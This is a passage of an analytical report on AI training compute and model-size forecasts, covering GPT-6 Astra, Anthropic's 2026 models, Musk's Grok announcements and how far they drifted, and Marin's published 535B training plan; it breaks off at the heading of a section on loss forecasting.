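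Developers can exceed these limits if they accept slower serving. GPT-4, with a leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters, was above the H100 limit, and OpenAI served it at less than 80 tokens per second. In 2024, a developer planning a model of several trillion parameters could expect it to be slow and expensive for users. It would also be slow to train with reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate millions of long attempts. This may be part of why OpenAI did not post-train GPT-4.5 as heavily as the smaller GPT-5. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* similarly speculates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was slow, expensive and short of reinforcement learning until Anthropic had enough of a new Amazon system with more memory.

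Epoch AI has tried to measure the hardware change with an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once, assuming that each has 262,000 tokens of stored context. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as an H200, a much larger advantage than its peak speed would suggest. Vera Rubin increases this by another factor of about 2.2. In a test on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated capacity, so the index is better for comparing chips than for predicting the capacity a company will get.

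A leaked parameter count should therefore be checked against the chips that will serve the model. A rumour that a model due in 2024 had 10 trillion parameters would have been hard to believe, but a single GB200 rack can hold a model of that size.

### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. When post-training was 1% of training compute, tripling it added only about 2% to the total. Once post-training equals pretraining, tripling it doubles the total, and as its share grows further, tripling it comes close to tripling the total. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had said early that year that they could keep up the growth of reinforcement learning for only one or two years. OpenAI was also adding chips faster than it was enlarging its runs. Epoch AI concluded on 26 September 2025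 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good text or training tasks could prove it wrong.

The forecast counts as preregistered because it was dated and named the model, although it gave a direction and no number. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it was the company's largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining for the first time (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). OpenAI has not given a figure in FLOPs.

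GPT-6 Astra's training compute can be estimated from its hardware. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion, which is consistent with renting 100,000 chips at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour each. The chips are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. At 40% utilisation, the run would use between 7.8 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOPs, about four or five times the 2.1 × 10^26 that OpenAI's "10x" implies for GPT-4.5. Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range to between 4 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27, which overlaps with the highest estimates for GPT-4.5. Even so, this estimate and OpenAI's own statement together make it very likely that Epoch AI was right.

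OpenAI had gone back to larger base models before GPT-6. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, called a model code-named Spud "a new pre-train" (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*). The company's pretraining loss also fell steeply that year. OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute for this (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*), so the loss alone can't confirm a forecast about compute.

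Even so, training compute did not return to the old trend of a hundredfold increase per generation, which would have put GPT-6 at about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs, some 200 times the estimate for Astra. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining to stay on the trend. OpenAI seems to have reached roughly that scale one generation later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's.

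Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after Astra's release that 400,000 GPUs were to come. Infobae presented this as the size of the next training run, which over the same number of days would give 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOPs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes the GPUs only as hardware due to come online. The second reading is safer, because OpenAI also needs chips for users and experiments, and Huang sells the chips. PC Gamer's article also mistakenly calls Astra's 100,000 chips "server racks". Each rack holds 72 chips, so taking the phrase literally would make the cluster 72 times too large.

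### Anthropic's smaller runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models at under 10^26 FLOPs. Such figures are rare for a whole company's releases. According to ITHome, he was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss, and his main point was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss.

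Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for "most" models, counting small models as much as large ones, so Anthropic's largest releases may be well above it. It is unclear whether he included reinforcement learning, or how he counted models that share a pretraining run. If some of the year's models reuse an older base, as the LessWrong writer guesses of Claude Opus 4.8, their pretraining compute would date from 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOPs, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so even a model built on Opus 4 could fall under Kaplan's limit.

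The statement can be compared with an earlier one about Anthropic's plans. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be "much bigger". Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's account that March. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. If that estimate is right, most of the 2026 models used less than three times as much compute. The prediction of "much bigger" models may still have been accurate for the few largest.

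Anthropic had the money for larger runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOPs takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $140 million at $2 an hour, so the quarter's spending would have paid for about 70 such runs. Much of the money must have gone to serving customers, and much of the rest to experiments, which took more compute than final runs at all three companies that Epoch AI examined. An estimate of the next Claude model's size based on Anthropic's total spending could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

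## Grok's announced parameter counts, 2024 to 2026

Grok is a family of models from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and the merged company now releases the models under the name SpaceXAI. Most large developers don't disclose parameter counts even after a release, but Musk often announces Grok's beforehand. He also announces release dates, sometimes several for the same model. The sizes he stated for models in training barely changed afterwards. Almost all the release dates slipped, and Grok 5, which he promised for early 2026, had still not come out by early December 2026.

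### Grok 3 and the Colossus cluster

Musk's early statements about Grok 3 gave chip counts. In July 2024 he wrote on X that training had begun on 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis and would produce the world's most powerful AI by December. Fortune (2024) reported in early September that the cluster, called Colossus, had come online only that weekend, so the July run probably started on part of it. Musk expected to double the cluster to 200,000 chips within a few months.

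He was right about the chips. *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the second 100,000 took another 92 days. But xAI announced Grok 3 on 19 February 2025, seven weeks after its end-of-December target. The doubling also made the training run's compute hard to estimate, because nobody outside xAI could know how much of the run would use the extra chips.

In November 2025, nine months after Grok 3's release and four months after Grok 4's, Musk said both were "based on" a 3-trillion-parameter model, so xAI may have served a smaller model. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Grok 4 only 1.7 trillion parameters. Outsiders can't check either figure, so the released size of Grok 4 is uncertain by a factor of 1.8.

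### Grok 5 at 6 trillion, and perhaps 10

Musk gave the 3-trillion figure at an investment conference, where he mainly discussed Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported him saying that Grok 5 was in training, would have 6 trillion parameters, and would arrive in early 2026. Buntz mentions an earlier plan to launch it at the end of 2025, so the date had already moved once. In August 2025, according to Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*, the plan was to begin training that September on a second cluster, which was expected to draw about a gigawatt of power by January 2026.

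On 8 April 2026 Musk listed seven models in training on Colossus 2, in a post reproduced in Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*. They were the image generator Imagine V2, two variants with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. Musk did not say whether the 6-trillion or the 10-trillion model would become Grok 5, and this was still undecided eight months later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). If xAI releases the larger model as Grok 5, the drift ratio for parameters will be 1.7.

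SpaceX was more cautious in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 passage that describes Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that the filing gives the size of the next generation only as "multiple trillions of parameters".

By Musk's account, Grok 5 had then been in training for at least six months, although large runs usually last two to four. 凤凰网 reports that he said in August that all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years would go into the training. xAI may have restarted the run, paused it, or counted preparatory work as training in November 2025. It could also add the SpaceX data in a later stage without restarting the run. Musk doesn't seem to have said which happened.

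Musk gave no active parameter count for any of these models, so their training compute is uncertain too. If Grok 5 had 6 trillion total parameters, about 184 billion would be active at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of total to active parameters, and about 860 billion at Llama 4 Behemoth's. By the rule of 6, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOPs at the first ratio and 1.6 × 10^26 at the second.

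### The models of 2026

While xAI trained these models on Colossus 2, people were using a much smaller Grok. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI* describes the schedule Musk set out in April. Grok 4.3, with 0.5 trillion parameters, entered beta testing on 17 April. Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, was to follow in early May, and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks later.

Grok 4.4 seems never to have come out. According to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), the production model still had about 0.5 trillion parameters in early June. Musk had just written that Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training, and its public release was due in mid-June. The next release was Grok 4.5, on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it the company's first model since it went public and acquired Cursor, a coding software start-up. SpaceXAI wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) that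 it had trained the model alongside Cursor. V9-Medium and Grok 4.5 are almost certainly the same model, since the size and the order of release match Musk's April schedule.

On 28 July, Musk wrote that the next version, Grok 4.6, "will be the 1.5T model with significantly improved SFT & RL" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*). In the same post, he gave 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 4.7 and said it would follow a few weeks later. Some accounts tied Grok 4.6 to a run of about 2 trillion parameters, but that figure probably belongs to Grok 4.7.

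SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a model built on Grok 4.5 and mentions no new base model. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, announces "a new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6. Neither page includes a parameter count.

On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was going through reinforcement learning, with a limited release planned for that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He did not give the model's size. 凤凰网 reported that several versions were still in beta testing in early December. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which implies a release by about February 2027.

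The table lists Musk's statements in order. Where he gave a vague date, it shows the calendar date that his words imply.

| Statement | Model | Announced size | Announced release | Actual size | Actual release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 | None given | December 2024 | 3 trillion (Musk, later) | 19 February 2025 | Musk on X |
| November 2025 | Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Early 2026 | Unknown | Not out by early December 2026 | IBTimes UK |
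| April 2026 | Grok 4.4 | 1 trillion | Early May | None | Apparently never | ITPUB |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Late May | 1.5 trillion (Musk) | 8 July 2026 | ITPUB |
| 5 June 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Mid-June | 1.5 trillion (Musk) | 8 July 2026 | Tech Times |
| 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.5 trillion | About 7 August | 1.5 trillion (Musk) | 12 August 2026 | Mullick |
| 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Late August | 2.1 trillion (Musk) | 21 September 2026 | Mullick |
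| 10 November 2026 | Grok 4.8 | None given | Limited release that week | Unknown | In beta, early December 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 | None given | January or February 2027 | Unknown | Not out by early December 2026 | IBTimes UK |

### How far the sizes moved

The drift ratio for parameters is 1 for every released model whose size Musk gave in advance, but this result comes from only two base models. Musk gave 1.5 trillion parameters for one in April, during training, and repeated the figure in June and July. He gave 2.1 trillion for the other in July, about eight weeks before its release.

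Musk's April list was a weaker guide to what the company would release. It doesn't include a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, so SpaceXAI either started that training run later or enlarged a model already in progress. Musk first mentioned the 2.1 trillion figure in late July, nearly 16 weeks after the list, which is enough time for a new run. The list also suggested that at least one model with 1 trillion parameters would be released, but none seems to have appeared.

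Training compute can change while the parameter count stays the same. Grok 4.6 has the same number of parameters as Grok 4.5, but the company gave it a longer "supplemental training run" on selected data before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Grok 4.7 has 40% more total parameters than Grok 4.6 but went on sale at the same price and, according to the company, runs at the same speed. Musk had expected it to be slightly slower. The speed may have stayed the same because the number of active parameters grew by less than 40%, or because the company spread the model over more chips.

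### How far the dates slipped

For nine of Musk's statements about release dates, the next table compares the wait he promised with the wait that followed. Three of the statements updated an earlier date. On 4 August, Musk said that Grok 4.6 would come out "probably next week", according to CometAPI (2026), which sells access to AI models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), published on 13 August, reported that he said Grok 4.7 would take another three to four weeks. On 2 September he promised it in ten days, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*.

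| Statement | Model | Pretraining | Days promised | Days taken | Days late | Taken ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Grok 3 | Under way | 162 | 212 | 50 | 1.3 |
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5 | Under way | 137 | Over 386 | Over 249 | Over 2.8 |
| About 17 April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Under way | 38 | 82 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 5 June 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Finished | 10 | 33 | 23 | 3.3 |
| 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Finished | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
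| 4 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Finished | 9 | 8 | On time | 0.9 |
| 28 July 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Unclear | 31 | 55 | 24 | 1.8 |
| 13 August 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Unclear | 24 | 39 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 2 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Unclear | 10 | 19 | 9 | 1.9 |

The days promised are approximate because this comparison treats "early 2026" as the end of March, the latest it could mean, and "a few weeks" as three. The median ratio of actual to promised wait is 1.8, so nearly doubling the waits Musk announced would have given more accurate estimates. If his latest predicted wait for Grok 5 grows by the same factor, the model will come out between late February and late April 2027.

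The dates Musk gave after pretraining had finished were off by at most 23 days, while those he gave during pretraining were off by at least 44. That difference comes largely from the shorter waits involved, since a model promised in ten days has less time to fall behind. The two groups overlap when measured as a multiple of the promised wait, and the worst ratio among the released models, 3.3, comes from a statement Musk made just after training had ended. With only three statements in each group, the record doesn't show that his forecasts improved once pretraining ended. The work left at that point, such as reinforcement learning and testing, may be harder to schedule than pretraining.

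Parameter counts can't be strictly compared with statements made before pretraining began. The clearest such statement is the plan to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025, a date xAI missed by more than 11 months, and Musk doesn't seem to have given a size for the model at the time. The evidence on sizes therefore covers only models whose configuration xAI had probably already fixed.

### The reasons for the delays

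Musk gave two causes in his November update on Grok 4.8. Engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the data for supervised fine-tuning, and they had replaced much of the software. IBTimes UK reports that xAI had run its reinforcement learning and model serving on the existing software packages JAX and SGLang, and replaced them with new code in C and C++. Engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, worked on the new code. According to 凤凰网, Musk said the rewrite took six to eight months and also covered pretraining.

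The rewrite can explain some of the delay in late 2026, but not why Grok 5 missed its first launch dates. Counting back six to eight months from November or December puts the start of the work between March and June. By then, Grok 5 had already missed its planned 2025 launch, and the first quarter of 2026 was over or nearly over.

The cluster is another possible cause, though Musk has not offered it as one. In early 2026 he wrote that Colossus 2 was already operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. *Войната за изкуствения интелект става по-жестока от войната за Космоса* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, puts its capacity that January at 0.4 gigawatts. The S-1 also suggests that Musk's claim was premature. In May it put the combined capacity of the two clusters at about 1 gigawatt. Buntz gives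 about 0.3 gigawatts for the first one, which leaves roughly 0.7 for Colossus 2, four months after it was supposed to reach a full gigawatt.

SpaceX also started renting out the capacity it had built to train Grok. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute across both clusters, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk* reports that the arrangement started with all of the first Colossus. Anthropic's contracts cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 凤凰网, more than three times the number xAI first used to train Grok 3. SpaceX must have weighed that income against a faster Grok 5, but the slow growth of Colossus 2 and the missed dates began before the rental.

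### One executive's posts

Musk is the source of both the planned and the released sizes, so a drift ratio of 1 mostly means that he gave the same figure twice. If he rounded up or counted something unusual both times, the error would cancel out of the ratio. The disagreement over whether Grok 4 has 1.7 or 3 trillion parameters shows how large such an error could be. BLOOM and Llama 3 405B are better evidence that a parameter count stays fixed once training starts, because their developers published detailed papers. The Grok figures are consistent with this but add little to the evidence.

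The dates are firmer evidence, since anyone can see when a model comes out. But the nine statements cover only five models, and three of them are about Grok 4.7, so one difficult stretch of work could explain several misses. All nine also come from Musk, who announces dates while engineers are still working on the model and has customers, investors and rivals to impress. The ratio of 1.8 is a reasonable correction for his next announcement, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio from a company that names a date only when the model is ready.

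His forecasts of quality also warrant some skepticism. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In the company's own comparison at release, Grok 4.7 scored lower on two of seven benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available when he made the prediction.

SpaceX's filing is harder to score because its figure for Grok 5, "multiple trillions" of parameters, is so vague. It would fit a model with 2.1 trillion parameters, the size of Grok 4.7, as well as one with 6 trillion or 10 trillion.

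## Marin: a training plan published before the run, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can check nearly everything about Marin, an open project for training language models, but almost nothing that Musk says about Grok's size. Before an experiment starts, the Marin team posts its goals and hypotheses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submits the configuration as code that anyone can review. It then publishes measurements in a public log as training proceeds. BigScience published live logs for BLOOM in 2022, as Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) points out, but Marin also publishes its reasoning and its failed experiments.

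David Hall and Percy Liang created Marin at Stanford University in 2024. Open Athena, a non-profit founded the same year to bring frontier AI to academia, now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin's 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter runs changed course several times, but its 535-billion-parameter run, in the second half of 2026, kept almost exactly to the figures published beforehand.

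### The 8B and 32B runs

Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. Google donated 512 cores of its TPU v5e chips. This goal fixed the parameter count but not the length of the run. According to Marin's *Tootsie 8B Main Phase ("original-ocelot")*, the engineers used about 4 million tokens per training step for the first 2.76 trillion tokens, then 12 million per step on a bigger cluster. They also tried a cooldown, a closing phase in which the learning rate falls steeply, but discarded the result and went back to a copy of the model saved at about 3.75 trillion tokens.

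Training reached 12.75 trillion tokens, or 6.1 × 10^23 FLOPs by the rule of 6. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, nobody planned the phases in advance, and the team made decisions as timelines and available data changed. There is therefore no planned token count for calculating a drift ratio for compute. The model matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests.

The 32B run had less stable hardware. Hall describes launching it between reservations, with barely tested settings, on preemptible chips, which the cloud provider can take back at any time. On most days one person kept it going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The batch size depended on which chips were free. It was normally 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, but Marin's engineers cut it to 7,680 when they had three blocks of chips, because 8,192 is not divisible by three. They restored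 it after moving to a single block of older, more reliable chips.

For about 70,000 steps the loss fell as expected, though with many more spikes than in the 8B run. The engineers tolerated the spikes at first because the loss recovered quickly and the model was well ahead of their other models for the same compute. Marin's log from the time lists several fixes they tried, including stricter limits on the size of each update and skipping steps with unusual losses. The instability continued, and at about 80,000 steps (roughly 2.7 trillion tokens) they replaced the architecture.

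The new architecture had QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares so that the scores can't grow without limit. The engineers carried over the trained parameters and continued training. QK-Norm adds only about 16,000 parameters to a model of this shape, so the model still had 32 billion.

The Marin team then had to redo the cooldown. According to Marin's description of the finished model, the second attempt, called Mantis, did far better than the first, called Bison, on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The compute spent on Bison counts as development compute. The parameter count did not change in either the 8B or the 32B run, although other things did, so the drift ratio for parameters is 1 in both.

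### Choosing 535 billion parameters

Over the following year Marin grew from one full-time engineer to ten. A foundation set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife then donated compute for a much larger run. Marin was to have 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 15 July 2026, and the team wanted the best model it could produce by December. Larry Dial, who led the design, allowed about 25 days to get the software running, 80 days for training and a 15-day buffer (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

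These constraints nearly determine the compute. Marin relies on 64 working chips in each 72-chip rack, so 768 chips make 12 racks, and the run used 11 of them, or 704 chips. Each peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. The run achieved 21.5% of that, as Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports. Over 80 days this gives

704 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.215 × 80 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs

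Marin's announced training compute was about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of 6, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, gives 2.5 × 10^24, 8% lower. Part of the gap may come from the token count, since Liang announced 18.75 trillion tokens and the project's GitHub page listed 18 trillion. The larger number raises the estimate to 2.6 × 10^24, and attention probably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

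For this compute budget, the Chinchilla formula would give a dense model with 150 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Marin chose a mixture of experts with about 780 tokens per active parameter and 34 per total parameter. Microsoft AI's compute-optimal range for such models, 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, would have given 47 to 67 billion active parameters, at least twice Marin's number. Dial lists compute optimality and the deadline among six influences on the model's size. Having few active parameters also suits Marin's plan to use the model for reinforcement learning.

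Dial writes that the utilisation the team could achieve influenced the design more than how efficiently an architecture learned or how fast it ran after training. Every week the engineers asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than launching immediately. With 80 days of training, a week's delay loses about 9% of the compute. To make up for that, the extra tuning would have to raise utilisation by about a tenth, for example from 21.5% to 23.6%.

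The total parameter count depended mostly on memory, and the plan for it changed before launch. The engineers first planned to train a model with 360 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, the largest that would fit on one rack with their existing method. That method divides the parameters among the chips for storage, but each chip gathers copies of the ones it needs before computing a layer. Experts made up about 97% of the parameters, so these temporary copies took up a lot of memory.

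Wojdyla describes the alternative, expert parallelism, in which each expert stays on its own chips and the tokens are sent to it. Chips no longer need to gather all the experts, so the same rack can train a larger model. During training, each parameter takes 16 bytes of memory, including the numbers used to update it. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 terabytes, and a rack has about 12.

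The drift ratio from the first plan to the launch configuration is 1.5 for total parameters and 1 for active parameters. An estimate based on the 360-billion-parameter plan would have been a third too low for the model's size but correct for its training compute.

### Preparing for the run

Dial thought the biggest risk was faults that nobody had anticipated, so the team used the new chips as much as possible in the month before launch and looked through the results by hand. In one run out of ten, a numerical error in a calculation split across chips corrupted a measurement of the model's output layer in about one step in 10,000. Finding such a fault during the main run could have meant a restart, as happened with OPT-175B.

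The team also trained four small models, using about 1% of the compute planned for the main run. The largest had 27.7 billion total parameters and 1.2 billion active parameters. The team used these models to publicly forecast the main run's loss. It also found a growing instability in them, which the engineers fixed by adding a penalty on very large outputs.

Most of the remaining preparation went into data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a process that began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Marin removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 14 billion tokens of text that contained benchmark answers. It sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how often the main run should draw from each group.

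The published plan included a rule for shortening the run. Huxiu reports that it covered hardware failures, falling utilisation and delays. If any of these occurred within the first 25% of the tokens, the team could lower the final token count and adjust the learning rate and data mixture to match. The learning rate would need adjusting because it falls linearly to 5% of its peak at the last step. Stopping at 60% of the planned tokens without changing the schedule would leave the learning rate at more than 40% of its peak, and the model would miss much of the improvement that comes as the rate falls.

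### What changed during the run

Training began in the middle of August 2026 and finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens.

| | At launch | At the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 535 billion | 535 billion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion planned | 18 trillion processed |
| Tokens per step | 46.1 million | 46.1 million |
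| Sending tokens to experts | Fixed space for each expert | Messages of varying length |
| Data mixture | Based on the small experiments | Revised, then a second phase |
| Length of each text sequence | About 4,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens |
| End of pretraining | 1 December | 5 November |

The drift ratio is 1 for both parameters and tokens. If the plan was Liang's 18.75 trillion tokens, the token ratio is 0.96. The planned compute covers only pretraining, including a later portion on different data that Marin calls mid-training. Post-training will add to the total.

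The run finished 26 days before the public date, mostly because that date included slack. Training was no faster than the engineers had expected. Dial's schedule had training ending around 28 October, or 12 November if the run used the whole buffer. The run launched at least a week later than that schedule allowed and took about 11 or 12 weeks, close to the planned 80 days.

The changes to the expert routing and the text length were probably connected. At launch, each expert had room for a fixed number of tokens in each step, and the system dropped any that did not fit. Wojdyla reports that 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts were dropped. A dropped token still passes through two shared experts that process every token, so it misses only part of the layer's processing.

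Longer sequences make the problem worse. At 46.1 million tokens per step, each rack gets 1,024 sequences if they are 4,096 tokens long, but only 64, or one per chip, if they are 65,536 tokens long. A few long documents on similar subjects can then overload the same experts. In earlier Marin experiments, lengthening the sequences from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens raised the drop rate from about 7% to about 40%. A routing method that lets chips send messages of different lengths avoids the fixed limit, so the switch probably made it practical to lengthen the sequences during the run.

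Open Athena had announced in September that the team would keep improving the model as it trained. The plan therefore allowed for changes to the data and routing but didn't specify them. None of these changes affected the training compute estimated by the rule of 6.

### The "crashed" label of 24 September

On 24 September, a public log on Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs, showed the 535B run as crashed at 14.6%. According to Weights & Biases' *Why is my run showing as crashed*, the service automatically applies this label when it stops receiving regular signals from the program that writes the log and that program has not reported a normal finish. The training program may have run out of memory or hit an error, a scheduler may have stopped the job, or the connection may have failed. In each case, engineers can restart from a saved copy of the model.

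The log appears to have stopped well before 24 September. If the run had been 14.6% complete that day, finishing in six weeks would have required about 36% utilisation, but Wojdyla reported 21.5% on 29 September. At that rate, the run must have been nearly half finished on 24 September and would have passed 14.6% around the end of August.

The log therefore probably covered only an early part of the run, and a new log probably began when the engineers restarted with different code or after a hardware fault. Marin had also split the 8B run across several logs. Hall wrote on 3 September that the system recovered from hardware failures automatically and that the team had not needed a pager for on-call engineers. Dial's published loss curve covers all 18 trillion tokens.

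If the run had really failed at 14.6%, it would have been early enough for the team to apply its shortening rule. The team did not need to, because the run processed every planned token. An outsider who took the label to mean that the run had ended there would have recorded about a seventh of the compute actually used.

### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee AI, a small American company, made a comparable run a few months earlier. It had specialised in adapting other developers' open models for customers, as Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* recounts, before deciding to pretrain its own. It rented 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and had money to use them for just over 30 days.

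| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 420 billion | About 398 billion |
| Time for pretraining | Just over 30 days | 33 days |
| Release | January 2026 | Preview about two months after the announcement |

The size and time figures come from Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which the company published with the model. The release date comes from Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, which the company published during training. Arcee disclosed the 420 billion figure only after the run, so it is weaker evidence than Marin's public plan.

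The drift ratio for total parameters is 0.95. The engineers increased the number of dense layers from three to six to keep token routing stable. A dense layer has one ordinary block instead of the 256 experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, so each replacement removed about 7 billion parameters. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview* gives the precise count of 398 billion.

Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about half of Marin's total. After 5 trillion tokens the engineers increased the batch size to speed up training. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the design emphasized stability because time and compute were limited.

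Arcee met its pretraining plan fairly closely, but its first release was a lightly post-trained preview, and a reasoning version was still in training. This was less than a customer might have expected in January.

### Why these plans held

Marin and Arcee each had a fixed number of chips for a fixed period. They could not add chips if the results were good, and leaving chips idle would have wasted the money or donation that provided them. The natural plan was to train for the whole period, as BigScience did with BLOOM, whose total compute also ended up almost exactly as planned. A company such as OpenAI can move chips between training, serving users and other experiments, and can extend a promising run. xAI planned Grok 5 around a cluster that was still under construction.

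Marin and Meta also had different incentives. According to Dial, a model meant to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality falls, so a somewhat disappointing one is still worth releasing, but a model meant to be customers' first choice is worth little unless it is among the best. This helps explain why Meta held back Behemoth after reportedly finishing it, while Marin had good reason to complete its model even if the loss came out worse than forecast. Marin also has no paying customers, so it couldn't sell them a smaller model under the planned name.

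Working in public doesn't seem to be enough to keep a plan stable. Marin also did so during the 32B run, and still had to replace the architecture and repeat the cooldown. Before the 535B run, the engineers had secure access to chips, a larger staff and experience from two mixture-of-experts runs of about 10^23 FLOPs each. They avoided large changes to those designs because the evidence that the earlier models trained stably would no longer have applied. Arcee, a commercial company, also kept its model's size and training time close to plan.

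Marin's figures stayed stable partly because the public plan was a launch configuration, set after the planned size had already risen from 360 to 535 billion parameters. OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans might change just as little after a run starts. But outsiders usually learn of those plans earlier, through leaks and remarks made before the design is final, and seldom learn the launch configuration.

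## Predicting a large run's loss from small runs, 2023 to 2026

Before the 535B run, Marin published a forecast of the run's loss along with its planned parameter and token counts. The engineers could set those counts directly, but the loss depends on how well the model learns. Even so, developers have forecast the final loss of large runs to within 1% from runs hundreds of times smaller. These forecasts cover only pretraining.

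### How the forecast works

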